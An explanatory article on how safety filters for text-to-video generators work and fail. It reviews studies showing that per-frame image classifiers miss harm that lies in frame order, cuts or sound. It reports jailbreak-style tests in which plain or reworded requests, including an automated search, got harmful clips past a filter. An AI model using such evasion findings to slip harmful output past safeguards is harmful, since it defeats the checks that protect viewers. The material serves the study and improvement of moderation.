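# Safety filtering for AI-generated video when harm appears only across frames or between sound and picture

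## How does a video generator decide what to block?

A text-to-video model produces a video clip from a written request, often with a reference image, sound or video as well. OpenAI's Sora and Google's Veo are well-known examples, and companies offer many such models as online services. Because these models can produce sexual, violent or otherwise harmful footage, the services add safety filters, which refuse a request or withhold a finished clip that breaks the rules. Most of these filters come from image generation, and a filter made for still images can miss harm that comes from the order of events or the pairing of sound and picture. A filter may also score only a few of a video's frames and miss harm that appears between them.

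### How a model makes a clip

MIT's *Hybrid AI model crafts smooth, high-quality videos in seconds* (2025) explains that diffusion models, such as Sora and Veo 2, process the entire video sequence at once. Most current models work this way, rather than drawing one frame after another as in stop-motion animation.

*On the Resilience of Text-to-Video Diffusion Models to Hardware Faults* (2026) describes the three main parts of a text-to-video diffusion model. A text encoder turns the request into numbers that represent its meaning. A denoiser starts from random noise and refines it over many steps, guided by those numbers. To save computation, it works on a compressed version of the clip instead of the pixels. A decoder then turns the result into frames.

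The frames depend on one another because the denoiser handles them together. *Count Once, Carry Through* (2026) describes how the open Wan models divide compressed frames into small patches, which the denoiser relates across space and time. A hand in the first second and the same hand in the third take shape in the same steps. All the frames are finished at the same time, so an ordinary image classifier has nothing to score until generation ends.

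Some newer models generate the soundtrack in the same process as the video. *LTX-2* (HaCohen, Brazowski and colleagues, 2026) describes a model built at the company Lightricks that has two linked denoising streams, a larger one for video and a smaller one for audio. The streams exchange information at every layer, and separate decoders then produce the frames and the sound.

Some video generators don't produce the whole clip at once. MIT describes CausVid, a system trained using a whole-clip model that generates video frame by frame, which is much faster and lets the user add instructions while the video is still being generated. A filter that checked only the opening request would miss those later instructions.

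The starting noise comes from a random number, the render seed. The same request gives a different clip when the seed changes, but can give an identical one when the seed, software and settings stay the same. Cao, Guo and colleagues tested both points on the open model LTX-Video in *The Temporal Moderation Gap* (2026), a study of harmful clips that pass safety filters. They re-rendered twelve clips from recorded seeds, and the filter's scores matched the logged ones to four decimal places. When they compared two different seeds, a harmful clip got past the filter with one seed but not with the other for 32% of their test targets. One safe clip is therefore weak evidence that the next clip from the same request will be safe, which is a good reason to check clips as well as requests.

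### One request from start to finish

Suppose a user asks for this: a cook slices tomatoes and tips them into a hot skillet.

The first safeguard is the choice of training data, which developers make long before a request arrives. According to the technical report *Wan* (2025), Wan's developers ran an internal safety model over all their training data and removed inappropriate material based on its score for NSFW ("not safe for work") content, meaning sexual, violent or disturbing imagery. This should make such imagery harder to produce, but other safeguards are still needed because a model can combine harmless things into a harmful scene.

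The next step is the prompt filter, which checks the request before any video exists. NVIDIA has documented one in unusual detail for Cosmos, its family of models that generate video for training robots. *Cosmos World Foundation Model Platform for Physical AI* (2025) describes two layers. The first reduces each word of the request to its root form, so that variants match a single entry on a list of blocked words, and rejects the whole request if any word matches. The second is a guard model, a separate model that judges whether a request or an output breaks a safety policy. NVIDIA uses Aegis, which it made by training the guard model Llama Guard further on its own safety data. Aegis sorts requests into categories such as violence, weapons, harassment and criminal planning, and NVIDIA chose the stricter of its two versions.

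*T2VShield* (Liang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a study of defences for video models, counts a match whenever a listed term appears anywhere in the text. A list containing "kill" would therefore block a request about cooking tomatoes in a skillet, because "skillet" contains those four letters. Cosmos compares whole words, so the request passes. *T2VShield* also tests a language classifier that scores a request's toxicity from 0 to 1 and blocks the request at 0.5 or above. The tomato request should score near zero.

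If the Cosmos prompt filter refuses a request, the user gets an error message and no video. If the request passes, another model rewrites it with more detail. According to NVIDIA's *cosmos3-nano-reasoner* page, which describes the same two-stage system for a newer Cosmos release, the rewriting also steers away from objectionable meanings. NVIDIA also tests whether the added detail introduces unsafe content that the user didn't ask for.

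The model now renders the clip, and an output check follows. The usual form is the per-frame check, which scores frames of the finished clip one at a time and blocks the clip if any score passes a threshold. How many frames it scores varies a good deal:

- *SANA-Streaming* (2026), a paper on a live video editor, suggests frames from the beginning, middle and end. If the classifier flags any of them, the system blocks the clip or sends it to a human reviewer. For stricter uses the paper suggests all frames, or short stretches of video.
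- Cao and colleagues rebuilt a typical filter from open-source parts and scored 8 evenly spaced frames out of 97, in clips that run for about four seconds.
- *Cosmos World Foundation Model Platform for Physical AI* describes a classifier that scores every frame. NVIDIA's system also pixelates any face larger than 20 by 20 pixels, a precaution that suits robot training and would ruin most other videos.

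A clip that passes goes to the user. In the set-up that Cao and colleagues model, a blocked clip comes back blank.

NVIDIA's testers sometimes send a harmless prompt and get unsafe content back, which NVIDIA gives as a practical reason to check the output even after carefully checking the request. It calls these cases the hardest to test for, because no fixed method produces them.

### The highest-score rule

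Imagine that the filter samples four frames of the cook and gives them these invented scores, where 0 means harmless and 1 means harmful: 0.08, 0.12, 0.61 and 0.10. The third frame shows red juice running down a knife. If the threshold is 0.45, the filter blocks the clip, because its highest score exceeds the threshold. In symbols, with *s*(*f*) for the score of a frame *f* and τ for the threshold:

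block the clip if max *s*(*f*) > τ, taken over the sampled frames.

The average of the four scores is about 0.23, so a rule that used the average would have correctly delivered the clip. But averaging would also dilute the high score from one second of real gore in a long, otherwise harmless video, so a cautious service prefers the maximum. The filter's mistake also depends on luck. With another render seed, the juice might run elsewhere or fall between two sampled frames, and the filter would pass the clip. A filter can also miss a harmful frame because it wasn't among the frames scored, which is called a sampling failure.

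Scoring more frames closes that gap but can also block more harmless clips. If a filter blocks any clip whose highest frame score crosses a fixed threshold, scoring 97 frames will block at least as many clips as scoring only 8 of them. If each harmless frame had an independent 1% chance of a false alarm, the filter would block about 8% of harmless clips when scoring 8 frames and about 62% when scoring 97. The real increase is much smaller because neighbouring frames look alike, but a service that starts scoring more frames still needs to recalibrate its threshold.

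### Where the threshold comes from

A common method for setting the blocking threshold needs only harmless clips. Developers run the filter on the clips, record each clip's highest frame score, and choose a threshold that only a small share of these scores exceed. Cao and colleagues used 30 clips and a target of 5%, which gave a threshold of 0.4494.

Thirty clips are very few for setting a threshold. Five per cent of 30 is one and a half clips, so the threshold depends on the one or two harmless clips that happened to score highest. When the researchers resampled their 30 clips 10,000 times, the threshold ranged from 0.281 to 0.881. For test requests in which harm unfolds as a sequence of actions, the share with at least one harmful clip out of four getting through rose from 27% to 62% over that range. Any absolute rate based on such a threshold is therefore very uncertain.

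Thresholds also can't be compared across filters, because each classifier has its own scale. *Robust and Generalizable Safety Steering for Text-to-Image Diffusion Transformers* (2026) runs NudeNet, an open-source nudity detector, at a default threshold of 0.6, which can't be called stricter or laxer than 0.45 on a different classifier.

### How to read a filter's results

To measure how much harm a filter catches, testers need harmful clips as well as harmless ones. They also need a judge, the model or person that decides whether a video counts as harmful in the experiment.

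| | Blocked | Delivered | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful clips | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Harmless clips | 45 | 855 | 900 |

Recall is the share of harmful clips that the filter blocks, here 80 of 100, or 80%. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless clips that it blocks, 45 of 900, or 5%. Precision is the share of blocked clips that are harmful, 80 of 125, or 64%. F1 combines precision and recall into one number. It is twice their product divided by their sum, here about 0.71.

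All of these measures depend on the threshold, and lowering it raises both recall and the false-positive rate. AUC, which doesn't depend on the threshold, is the probability that a detector scores a random harmful item above a random harmless one. If two harmful clips score 0.7 and 0.3 and two harmless ones score 0.4 and 0.1, the harmful clip scores higher in three of the four harmful-harmless pairs, so the AUC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gives 1. A good AUC means the scores help separate harmful clips from harmless ones, but there may still be no usable threshold, since a service with millions of harmless clips may tolerate only a very low false-positive rate.

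Studies of jailbreaks, which are requests built to get prohibited content past a system's safeguards, mostly report the attack success rate, the share of attempts that yield a video judged harmful and not blocked. This rate also depends on the render seed, because the same request can fail on one try and succeed on another. If each clip has a 5% chance of success and tries are independent, a request that gets four tries succeeds at least once about 19% of the time. A study could correctly report either figure, so readers need to know whether it measures success per clip or per request.

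### Why filters for pictures guard video

Providers check video frame by frame mainly because of cost. Cao and colleagues write that providers keep this check because it is cheap and carries over unchanged from image moderation. An existing image classifier can score frames from any generator without new training. Changing the generator is harder. In their comparison of defences, Liang and colleagues note that retraining a model to resist harmful requests requires access to its internals, which users of closed commercial systems lack. They rate word lists as adding little computation and output review by the large model GPT-4o as adding a lot. In *VSG-Safe*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues similarly argue for output checks because developers can train them once and attach them to any video model.

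The habit runs deep enough that NVIDIA, which did train a classifier of its own for Cosmos, trained it on single frames.

Schramowski, Tauchmann and Kersting originally designed Q16, the classifier in the filter that Cao and colleagues rebuilt, to help people document large image collections (*Can Machines Help Us Answering Question 16 in Datasheets*, 2022). It is named after a question in a standard questionnaire for datasets, which asks whether the data might be offensive, threatening or otherwise upsetting to view. Q16 builds on CLIP, a model that learned to match pictures with captions from 400 million examples. The researchers used images with human moral ratings to tune two short stored prompts, one for acceptable and one for inappropriate content, and the classifier reports which prompt an image resembles more.

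Q16's best version reached a precision of 0.95 and a recall of 0.97, but on a favorable test set. The set contained 962 images with clearly negative ratings and 712 with clearly positive ones, and left out the neutral images in between. More than half of the test images were therefore inappropriate. The figures imply a false-positive rate of about 7%. If only one image in a hundred were harmful, the same classifier would have a precision of roughly 12%, so most of the images it blocked would be harmless. False positives did little damage in Q16's original use, where it flagged images broadly by design. It selected some 40,000 of the 1.2 million images in the ImageNet collection, and people made the final decisions. An automatic filter has no human review unless the service pays for it.

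Researchers still rely on Q16 in 2026. *Safe Image Generation via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses it as an independent check on its results, and *InGuard* (2026) lists it among widely deployed image classifiers, along with NudeNet and the safety checker that comes with the image model Stable Diffusion. InGuard also warns that these tools target different kinds of content, so a service that needs to block gore can't assume that a nudity detector will help.

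These older filters did much worse than OpenAI's Moderation API in at least one direct comparison. For *When Understanding Becomes a Risk* (2026), two people labelled 400 generated images as safe or unsafe and settled their disagreements by discussion. The Stable Diffusion checker agreed with the human labels on 59.0% of the images, a classifier from the 2023 study *Unsafe Diffusion* on 73.5%, and OpenAI's Moderation API on 89.2%.

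## What kinds of harm are invisible in a single frame?

Scoring more frames helps when the filter skipped a harmful frame, but not when every frame would pass on its own. The harm may then come from movement, editing or sound, and a filter must do something different to detect each one.

### Brief frames and innocent stages

Suppose a cartoon about a picnic shows an obscene gesture for a quarter of a second. An ordinary image classifier can recognise the gesture, so the main risk is that no frame showing it gets checked. Cao, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Budgeted Safety Verification for Streaming Video Generation*, put the chance of scoring at least one harmful frame at no more than *kd*/*N*, where *k* is the number of frames scored, *N* is the number of frames in the clip and *d* is the number of frames in the harmful burst. With 8 of 97 frames scored and a burst of 6 frames, the chance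 is at most 8 × 6 / 97, or about 49%.

*VMDT* (Potter, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a set of safety and reliability tests for video models, includes rapid flashing that may trigger photosensitive epilepsy among the risks that no still can show. A white frame and a black frame are each harmless, but alternating them fast enough can be dangerous, so a filter has to compare brightness across consecutive frames. The tests themselves are poorly suited to detecting this because GPT-4o judged only ten frames from each clip of up to ten seconds, usually too few to reveal several flashes a second.

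Harm is harder to detect when each stage of an action looks innocent. Examples from Cao, Ding and colleagues include a hand moving toward a stove, someone climbing over a railing and a crowd surrounding one person. If a clip of a child about to get burned on a stove is played backwards, the same frames show the child pulling away. A filter therefore has to detect the direction of the movement and predict roughly where it leads. This harm is order-dependent, which means that it disappears when the frames are shuffled.

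When a filter misses a harmful clip, it can be hard to tell whether the filter skipped a harmful frame or the harm exists only in the order of the frames. In *The Temporal Moderation Gap*, Cao and colleagues separate the two by scoring all 97 frames of a clip that got through. If every frame passes, a skipped frame can't explain the miss. A frame passes if the image classifier Q16 scores it below their threshold, but a person might still object to it. So whether a harm is invisible in single frames depends on the checker.

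### Cuts, and things never shown together

A clip shows the supporters of a football club walking to a match, then cuts to pigs at a trough. Either shot would pass a filter on its own. The insult is in the comparison, and to catch it a filter would have to recognise what each shot depicts and work out why someone put them side by side. The insult remains if the shots are swapped, so a filter that ignored order could in principle catch it, as long as it considered the shots together.

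Film-makers call this montage, and the usual example is an experiment by the Soviet director Lev Kuleshov. *Cryptic Emotions and the Emergence of a Metatheory of Mind* describes how he placed the same shots of an actor's blank face around an open coffin in one version and a bowl of soup in another. Audiences reportedly saw grief or hunger in the unchanged face. The films are lost, and attempts to repeat the result have had mixed success. In *Context shapes evaluation of emotional valence, not emotional categorization* (Szaszkó and Loebus, 2026), 32 students saw a photograph and then a neutral face. On a scale from 1 (negative) to 7 (positive), the faces averaged 3.98 after pleasant photographs and 3.87 after unpleasant ones, and the photographs had no effect on which emotion the students named. This was a strict test, because the faces looked straight at the camera and had no visible connection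 to the photographs. Still, the result suggests that a cut alone can be a weak signal, and that two reviewers may disagree about what it means.

People agree much more about whether a clip is harmful when its maker has a clear message in mind. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Distributed Implicit Harm*, had 20 people judge 144 videos. One group watched whole videos and another saw only the separate parts, in shuffled order. When harmful videos were built from a series of harmless scenes, the first group judged them harmful 96% of the time and the second 2.5%. The researchers had designed those videos to work this way and discarded the ones that didn't, but harmful videos they collected from social media gave similar figures, 94% and 6%. Increasing the number of frames from 8 to 64 hardly changed the accuracy of the AI models they tested on such videos, so the 8 frames probably already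 contained the necessary information and the models failed to connect it.

Sometimes the harm depends on a physical connection between people or objects that never appear in the same frame. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, the camera moves from a person holding a knife, to the knife, to a second person. They write the scene as a chain of relations in which the first person holds the knife, the knife points toward the second person, and therefore the first person threatens the second. To build that chain, a filter has to keep track of the people and objects that have appeared, recognise them if they return, and infer how they relate to one another in a space that no single frame shows in full.

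### A harmless picture changed by its sound

*The Effect of Background Music in Shark Documentaries* (Nosal, Keenan and colleagues, 2016) found that viewers rated sharks more negatively when the footage was accompanied by ominous music than by uplifting music or silence. Viewers are often unaware of this influence. When asked what shaped their interpretation, they mostly credit the picture, according to *The influence of background music and narrative setting on anthropomorphic judgements*, a study of killer whale footage.

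Composed harm arises when inputs that are each harmless become harmful together. For example, a clip of a new pupil reading aloud in class is harmless, and so is a recording of laughter, but combining them mocks the pupil. In what *Multi2AV-Safety* (2026) calls diluted harm, by contrast, one input is harmful by itself and harmless ones surround it.

A transcript of the soundtrack wouldn't reveal the problem, since laughter has no words. In *Beyond the Explicit*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) collected 7,110 short videos from platforms such as Douyin and Instagram and built a detector for them. The detector receives a transcript, a description of the speaker's emotional tone and a description of background sounds. They reason that harmless words can be said in a harmful way, and that ordinary speech or music can mask a harmful event. A filter therefore has to analyze the sound as well as the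 transcript, and relate the sound to what is on screen at that moment.

### How researchers classify these harms

The common test set is still one from 2024. Miao, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *T2VSafetyBench*, drew on the usage policies of OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic and on a survey of dozens of AI safety practitioners. They arrived at 14 categories in four groups:

- Content: pornography, borderline pornography, violence, gore and disturbing content.
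- Legal and rights-related: public figures, discrimination, political sensitivity, and copyright and trademark infringement.
- Societal: illegal activities, and misinformation and falsehoods.
- Temporal: sequential action, dynamic variation and coherent contextual risk.

In sequential action, the individual frames are harmless but the continuous action isn't. One test prompt describes someone creepy who keeps getting closer. In dynamic variation, the harm appears as one thing turns into another, as when a man eating a burger becomes a pig. Coherent contextual risk comes from linking elements that appear at different times, such as subtitles or the two halves of a swear word shown on a billboard.

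The full set has 5,151 prompts. Of these, 1,787 come from VidProM, a collection of 1.67 million prompts by real users. Miao and colleagues kept the VidProM prompts that a text classifier rated above 0.8 for unsafe content, then reviewed them by hand. They wrote another 665 to match unsafe still images, and took 302 from a prompt-sharing website and 87 from an older set of hand-written prompts. GPT-4 generated 1,558 more, and jailbreak methods produced the remaining 752.

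Most of these sources are poorly suited to the temporal categories. A text classifier detects explicit wording, which a request for a harmless-looking sequence may not contain, and a still image has no sequence. The temporal prompts therefore probably came mainly from GPT-4. If so, the benchmark measures how models handle temporal harms that GPT-4 generated, and is weaker evidence about what users actually request.

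The judging is also weaker in these categories. GPT-4o saw one frame per second along with the prompt, while at least three volunteers watched each full video. The correlation between GPT-4o's judgments and the volunteers' was 0.868 for violence but 0.627 for coherent contextual risk, the lowest of all 14 categories. Miao and colleagues suggest that the model didn't fully understand such scenes. But for each of the nine generators tested, it marked more videos in that category as unsafe than the volunteers did, which looks more like over-flagging. The prompt spelled out the harmful idea, and GPT-4o may have relied on it despite instructions to judge only the frames. A low rate of harmful videos in the temporal categories can also mislead, because some generators of the time were too weak to produce the sequence.

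Zhang and colleagues classify videos by the span of frames a filter has to check. In a camera shot, any single frame shows everything relevant. In a continuous take, the meaning develops over neighbouring frames. In a discontinuous take, it is spread over frames that aren't adjacent, often with unrelated footage between them. The scheme covers only visual content.

Wang and colleagues define this kind of harm by splitting a video into parts, either scenes in time or picture and sound. Every part must be harmless alone, and some combination of two or more must be harmful. The link between scenes can be an analogy, a contrast, a developing story or a suggestion of something off screen. The definition excludes a harmful action within one unbroken shot, because the scene containing it is already harmful by itself.

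The three schemes fit the cases above only roughly:

| Case | Temporal category | Shot type | Harmless parts that combine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful frame that is merely brief | None; counts as gore, violence and so on | Camera shot | None, as one part is harmful |
| Action in innocent stages | Sequential action | Continuous take | Scenes, if the action spans several |
| Meaning created by a cut | Coherent contextual | Discontinuous take | Scenes |
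| Relation between things never shown together | None of its own | Usually discontinuous take | Scenes |
| Harmless picture changed by sound | None | None | Picture and sound |

The table has no row for dynamic variation, which resembles an action in stages, except that the filter must also detect that the man has turned into the pig. The blanks in the last row matter more than this omission, because a filter could do well on the 2024 test set without processing any sound.

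### Facts outside the clip

Some harms would escape even a filter that understood every frame and every word. *HarmVideoBench* (Wu, Kang and colleagues, 2026) has three multiple-choice questions about each of 1,379 harmful videos. The first is about what is directly visible or audible, the second about the clip's message, and the third about a meaning that depends on outside knowledge. The best off-the-shelf model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got 96.0% right on the first question, 84.6% on the second and 65.8% on the third. Trained annotators scored above 96% on all three. Every video in the set is harmful, so the scores don't measure how often a model would flag a harmless one.

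The outside knowledge in that test is mostly cultural, such as a gesture that is hateful only in a particular community, and a model can learn it. But no model can tell from a clip alone whether the person in it agreed to appear, or whether the flood it shows really happened. Several of the 2024 categories depend on facts like these, including unauthorised use of a public figure's likeness, copyright infringement and misinformation. One test prompt describes a farmer illegally growing poppies. The frames would show a farmer and some poppies, but the crop's legality depends on the farmer's licence and the local law. To settle such questions, a service needs records, such as proof of consent, however good its video analysis is. The harm may also begin after delivery, when a user posts an obviously staged clip with a caption that presents it as news.

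### Fiction, news and education

The clip of a hand reaching toward a stove could come from a film that teaches parents to prevent burns. A crime drama has to show threats, and a news reconstruction may have to show a crowd closing in on someone. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that "unsafe" has no single accepted definition, and treat their seven categories, which include armed threats and self-harm, as things to detect rather than as a judgement that the content is harmful. By that standard, a detector is correct to flag the threat in a thriller, and the service decides whether to block the film.

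Researchers test whether filters overreact to harmless videos. Wang and colleagues made harmless videos with sensitive elements from the same subject areas as the harmful ones, and people who watched them in full judged them harmful only 3% to 5% of the time. Li and colleagues also included harmless videos that resemble harmful ones in theme or appearance. These tests show whether a filter can tell a sensitive subject from a harmful message. They don't help when the same sequence can serve either a harmless or a harmful purpose, because no detector can separate identical frames. The request might state the purpose, but a user could falsely claim to be making a safety film.

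Li and colleagues report strong agreement among their ten annotators, with a kappa of 0.82 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). But the annotators had trained together, helped to define harm and collected the videos themselves. This shows that a team can apply its own rules consistently, but other viewers might draw the line elsewhere, especially for the category of videos that promote "inappropriate social values".

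The line is hard to draw in practice. In their study of streaming video, Cao, Ding and colleagues generated clips from plainly harmless requests set in risky domains. Their automatic judge flagged 23.8% of these clips as harmful, against 2.7% for ordinary requests, and they conclude that the generator added harm nobody had asked for. They may well be right, since a blinded audit by 50 people found the judge's precision to be 96.1% overall. But innocent footage looks most like harm in risky domains, so some of those clips may have been false alarms.

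## Can checks on single frames catch harm carried by their order?

A per-frame check can't tell a harmful clip from a harmless one that contains the same frames in a different order. Cao and colleagues prove this in a few lines of *The Temporal Moderation Gap*. Most of their paper deals with the harder questions of how often video generators make such clips and whether people find them harmful.

### Four frames, forwards and backwards

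In four frames from a hypothetical clip, a child stands across the kitchen from a hot stove, walks over, raises a hand and holds it just above the burner. If an image classifier gives these frames scores of 0.05, 0.10, 0.22 and 0.31, and the blocking threshold is 0.45, the clip passes because no frame reaches the threshold.

Played backwards, the clip shows a child moving away from a stove. The scores are now 0.31, 0.22, 0.10 and 0.05, and the highest is still 0.31. The highest score is the same in all 24 possible orders of the four frames, because reordering the scores doesn't change the largest one.

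The general proof is no longer than that. Let *V* be a clip, let *V*′ be the same frames in any other order, and let *b* be the highest frame score. Then

*b*(*V*′) = max *s*(*f*) = *b*(*V*),

because both sides take the maximum over the same frames. If the check blocks a clip whenever *b* exceeds the threshold, it gives *V* and *V*′ the same verdict at every threshold.

Adding or averaging the four scores doesn't help, because the sum is 0.68 and the average is 0.17 in either direction. Cao and colleagues extend the argument to any checker that turns each frame into a list of numbers, pools the lists in a way that ignores order, and passes the result to another network for a decision. *Deep Sets* (2017), a paper on neural networks for unordered collections, uses this design so that order can't affect the answer. Its networks add up the items' representations or take the maximum. Making the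 final network larger wouldn't help, because it would still receive the same input for a clip and a shuffled version of it.

NVIDIA's filter for its Cosmos models is one example of such a check. According to *Cosmos World Foundation Model Platform for Physical AI*, it converts each frame into a numerical summary, classifies the summary with a small network, and flags the whole video if any frame falls into an unsafe class. This is the highest-score rule with yes-or-no scores, so the proof applies to this filter.

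In their proof, Cao and colleagues give each clip a harm score from 0 to 1 and count it as harmful above 0.5. If a clip scores above 0.5 and a reordering of its frames doesn't, an order-blind check has to pass both or block both. They conclude that order-dependent harm is "undetectable", which is a little too strong, because lowering the threshold in the stove example to 0.30 would block the harmful clip. It would also block the clip of the child backing away, and probably a good deal of ordinary kitchen footage.

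How much this matters depends on whether the harmless version occurs in practice. Hardly anyone asks for a randomly shuffled clip, but a child backing away from a stove is an ordinary thing to film. Other sequences make sense in only one direction. Sadhu and Cooper (2026), in *What Do Verifiable Rewards Teach Video-Language Models About Time?*, point out that physical clues can reveal what came first even after shuffling. For example, a vase is whole before it is broken. A model that compared all the frames could use such clues without knowing the original order. The highest-score rule can't use them because it scores each frame separately.

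### What happens between the sampled frames

The filter that Cao and colleagues rebuilt scores only 8 of a clip's 97 frames. If those 8 are evenly spaced and include the first and last, about 13 frames go unscored between each scored frame and the next, or roughly half a second in a four-second clip.

The order of frames can still affect a check like this. Suppose four frames score 0.10, 0.90, 0.10 and 0.10, and the check looks only at the first and third. It passes the clip, but it would block a shuffle that put the 0.90 frame first. The verdict changes because a harmful frame moved into a sampled position, regardless of what the sequence means.

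Scoring every frame avoids missing harmful frames because they weren't sampled, but a clip could still be harmful even if every frame passes. The proof shows that no check that ignores frame order can distinguish such a clip from harmless reorderings of the same frames. It can't show how many such clips exist, so Cao and colleagues had to generate some.

### How often plain requests got through

The test requests came from the benchmark by Miao and colleagues, with 52 from the sequential-action category and 71 from the coherent-contextual category. The test excluded the third temporal category, in which one thing turns into another. The open model LTX-Video rendered each request with four different seeds.

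The filter had two parts, a list of blocked words and the image classifier Q16 applied to eight frames. The word list blocked only about 4% of the original requests, so it had little effect. The judge was Qwen2.5-VL-7B, an open model that takes both images and text. It was given the same eight frames in order and rated how strongly the clip as a whole showed the harm. A request counted as successful if it passed the filter and the judge rated its clip above 50 out of 100.

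With the benchmark's own wording, 17 of the 52 sequential-action requests (32.7%) produced at least one such clip in four tries. Overall, 26 of the 208 clips (12.5%) were harmful in this way. If each clip had an independent 12.5% chance, about 41% of the requests would have produced at least one. The lower observed figure suggests that some requests produce harmful clips repeatedly and others rarely or never do.

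With only 52 requests, sampling error alone gives a range of about 22% to 46%, and setting the threshold on just 30 harmless clips adds more uncertainty. Even at the strictest threshold those clips support, more than a quarter of the requests produced a harmful clip that passed the filter.

The 32.7% and 12.5% figures are percentages of all attempts, including those in which LTX-Video made nothing harmful, so they don't measure the share of harmful clips that the filter missed. If the model often failed to produce the requested sequence, that share may be much higher.

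Cao and colleagues also tried three ways of rewording the requests: a paraphrase, a version that split the scene into parts, and an automated search that kept whichever wording worked best. They scored the search on seeds it had not used, because reusing seeds inflates success rates. The results for the sequential-action requests were:

| Wording | Clips that got through | Requests with at least one such clip | Requests with at least one that passed on all 97 frames |
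|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 12.5% | 32.7% | 25.0% |
| Paraphrase | 8.2% | 28.8% | 19.2% |
| Split scene | 12.0% | 38.5% | 17.3% |
| Automated search | 16.3% | 44.2% | 36.5% |

The search has the highest figure in every column, but 52 requests are too few to tell whether it beats the original wording. It succeeded on 15 requests where the original failed and failed on 9 where the original succeeded, a split that chance could easily produce (*p* = 0.31). The data support the claim that people don't need clever wording to get harmful clips past this filter, but they don't show that clever wording is useless. Cao and colleagues acknowledge that their sample can't settle whether it helps.

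### What scoring every frame recovered

Across the four wordings and both categories, 107 harmful clips passed the filter. Cao and colleagues rendered each one again from its seed and scored all 97 frames. In 35 clips, Q16 scored at least one frame above the threshold, so the filter had missed these because of which frames it sampled. The other 72 passed on every frame, including 20 of the 26 clips made with the original wording.

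Scoring all the frames is thus worth doing, but it leaves about two-thirds of the problem unsolved. The figure of 35 recovered clips may also overstate the gain, because the researchers kept the threshold they had set for 8 frames. A service that recalibrated the threshold for 97 frames would recover fewer clips.

The researchers tested whether a better image classifier would catch the harm by showing Qwen2.5-VL single frames from 29 saved clips that had passed Q16 on every frame. It flagged 7 of the clips (24.1%) and missed the rest, although it is a small model by the standards of late 2026. The 7 flagged clips also weaken the claim that the harm in clips that pass Q16 lies purely in the order of the frames, because each contained at least one frame that Qwen2.5-VL flagged on its own.

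### The zero for coherent-contextual requests

None of the 71 coherent-contextual requests succeeded in their original wording, and rewording them raised the success rate to at most 4%. The filter probably doesn't explain these low rates, because the generator may be unable to produce what was requested. A generator that can't draw legible letters, for example, will fail at the prompt for a swear word on a billboard even without a filter. When Miao and colleagues tested nine generators from 2024, volunteers judged between 7% and 46% of the clips in this category unsafe, depending on the generator.

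The judge may also have missed some harm, since even GPT-4o, a much larger model, had trouble with this category. The new study counted a success only when the generator produced the harm, the filter passed it and the judge recognised it, so the zero could result from a failure at any of these steps.

### Other generators

Cao and colleagues repeated the sequential-action test on four more open generators: AnimateDiff, a small version of Wan2.1 and two sizes of CogVideoX. The original wording succeeded on 29% to 46% of the requests. They present this as agreeing with LTX-Video's 32.7%, but LTX-Video had four tries per request and the others had one. The fair comparison is with LTX-Video's 12.5% per clip, and the original wording succeeded between two and four times as often on the other generators.

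These generators may render the requested actions more convincingly, or Q16 may give lower scores to the look of their frames. The study can't separate these explanations, and there may be others. The figures are also rough, each with a margin of around 15 percentage points either way, because there were only about 40 requests per generator.

All five generators are open models. The researchers didn't test any live service, because outsiders can't see which filters companies run. The study shows a weakness in a common method, but its rates aren't estimates for Sora, Veo or any other commercial product.

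### Do people see the harm?

So far a single AI model has decided which clips were harmful. To check its judgments, Cao and colleagues recruited 110 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people to do short tasks. They rated 61 clips that had got past the filter and 64 harmless control clips from the same generator.

The researchers divided the participants into five groups of 22. One group watched the clips normally, and the other four each saw one altered version: shuffled, reversed, as eight still frames, or as a single frame. Nobody saw the same clip twice, because a repeat would have revealed the study's purpose. Participants rated how strongly each item showed the harm, from 0 to 100, and a rating above 50 counted as a vote to block.

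| What people saw | Blocked, clips that passed the filter | Blocked, harmless controls |
|---|---|---|
| Normal video | 70.6% | 5.0% |
| Eight stills | 59.8% | 4.6% |
| Shuffled video | 16.0% | 4.6% |
| Reversed video | 12.9% | 5.0% |
| One frame | 9.8% | 4.6% |

The majority verdict differed between the normal and shuffled versions of 37 clips. In 35 of those, the majority blocked the normal version and passed the shuffled one. Wang and colleagues found a similar contrast between whole videos and their separate parts, using different videos and viewers.

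People blocked the eight stills almost as often as the full video, even though stills have no smooth motion. After subtracting the rate for controls, the effect for stills was about 84% as large as for the full video. Most of the harm therefore seems to come from the order of the frames, with motion adding a smaller amount. The filter already scores these eight frames, so for four-second clips, a service might catch much of this harm without looking at more frames if it had a model that could interpret the eight together and in order.

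However, no group saw the eight stills in shuffled order, so the drop from 59.8% to 16.0% may come from the change of order, the change from stills to video, or both. For *Only Time Can Tell*, Sevilla-Lara, Zha and colleagues (2019) asked people to name actions in shuffled clips, but found that the clips were unpleasant to watch. Slowing them down didn't help, because viewers still tried to connect each frame to the next. They then showed frames alternately on the left and right of the screen, which removed the impression of movement. People could still recognise most kinds of action. Only 50 of 574 classes were listed as needing the correct order, and sneezing and yawning were among the pairs that people confused.

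People might therefore have recognised more harm in shuffled stills than in flickering shuffled video, so 16.0% may underestimate how much harm the frames convey without their order. The reversed clips partly address this objection, because they move smoothly and people blocked them even less often. But reversing a clip can also change what happens in it, so that a child retreats from danger, for example. The result is therefore better evidence that direction matters than that smooth motion doesn't.

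The figure for single frames needs more caution because the question repeated the judge's instructions, which for sequential-action clips describe an unsafe action that "emerges only from the SEQUENCE of frames". Someone looking at one frame therefore has good reason to answer zero whatever it shows. Comparisons within the single-frame group are more informative, since everyone in it answered the same question. They blocked 5.4% of frames from clips that had passed Q16 on every frame, hardly more than the 4.6% for controls. They blocked 13.7% of frames from sampling failures, as one would expect if those clips contain some visibly harmful frames.

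### How far the judge can be trusted

On normal video, the judge and the majority of viewers agreed fairly well, with a kappa of 0.61. People confirmed 87% of the clips that the judge labeled harmful. Cao and colleagues multiply their main results by this percentage, which lowers the share of sequential-action requests that succeeded from 32.7% to 28.5%, and the share with a clip that passed on every frame from 25.0% to 21.8%.

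That correction is approximate. The 61 clips in the study were the ones whose files the researchers happened to have saved. Most came from the automated search and none from the original wording, so the 87% was measured on different clips than the ones it is used to correct. The correction also adjusts only for the judge's false alarms. If people would have objected to some clips that the judge called safe, the true rates are higher than the corrected ones.

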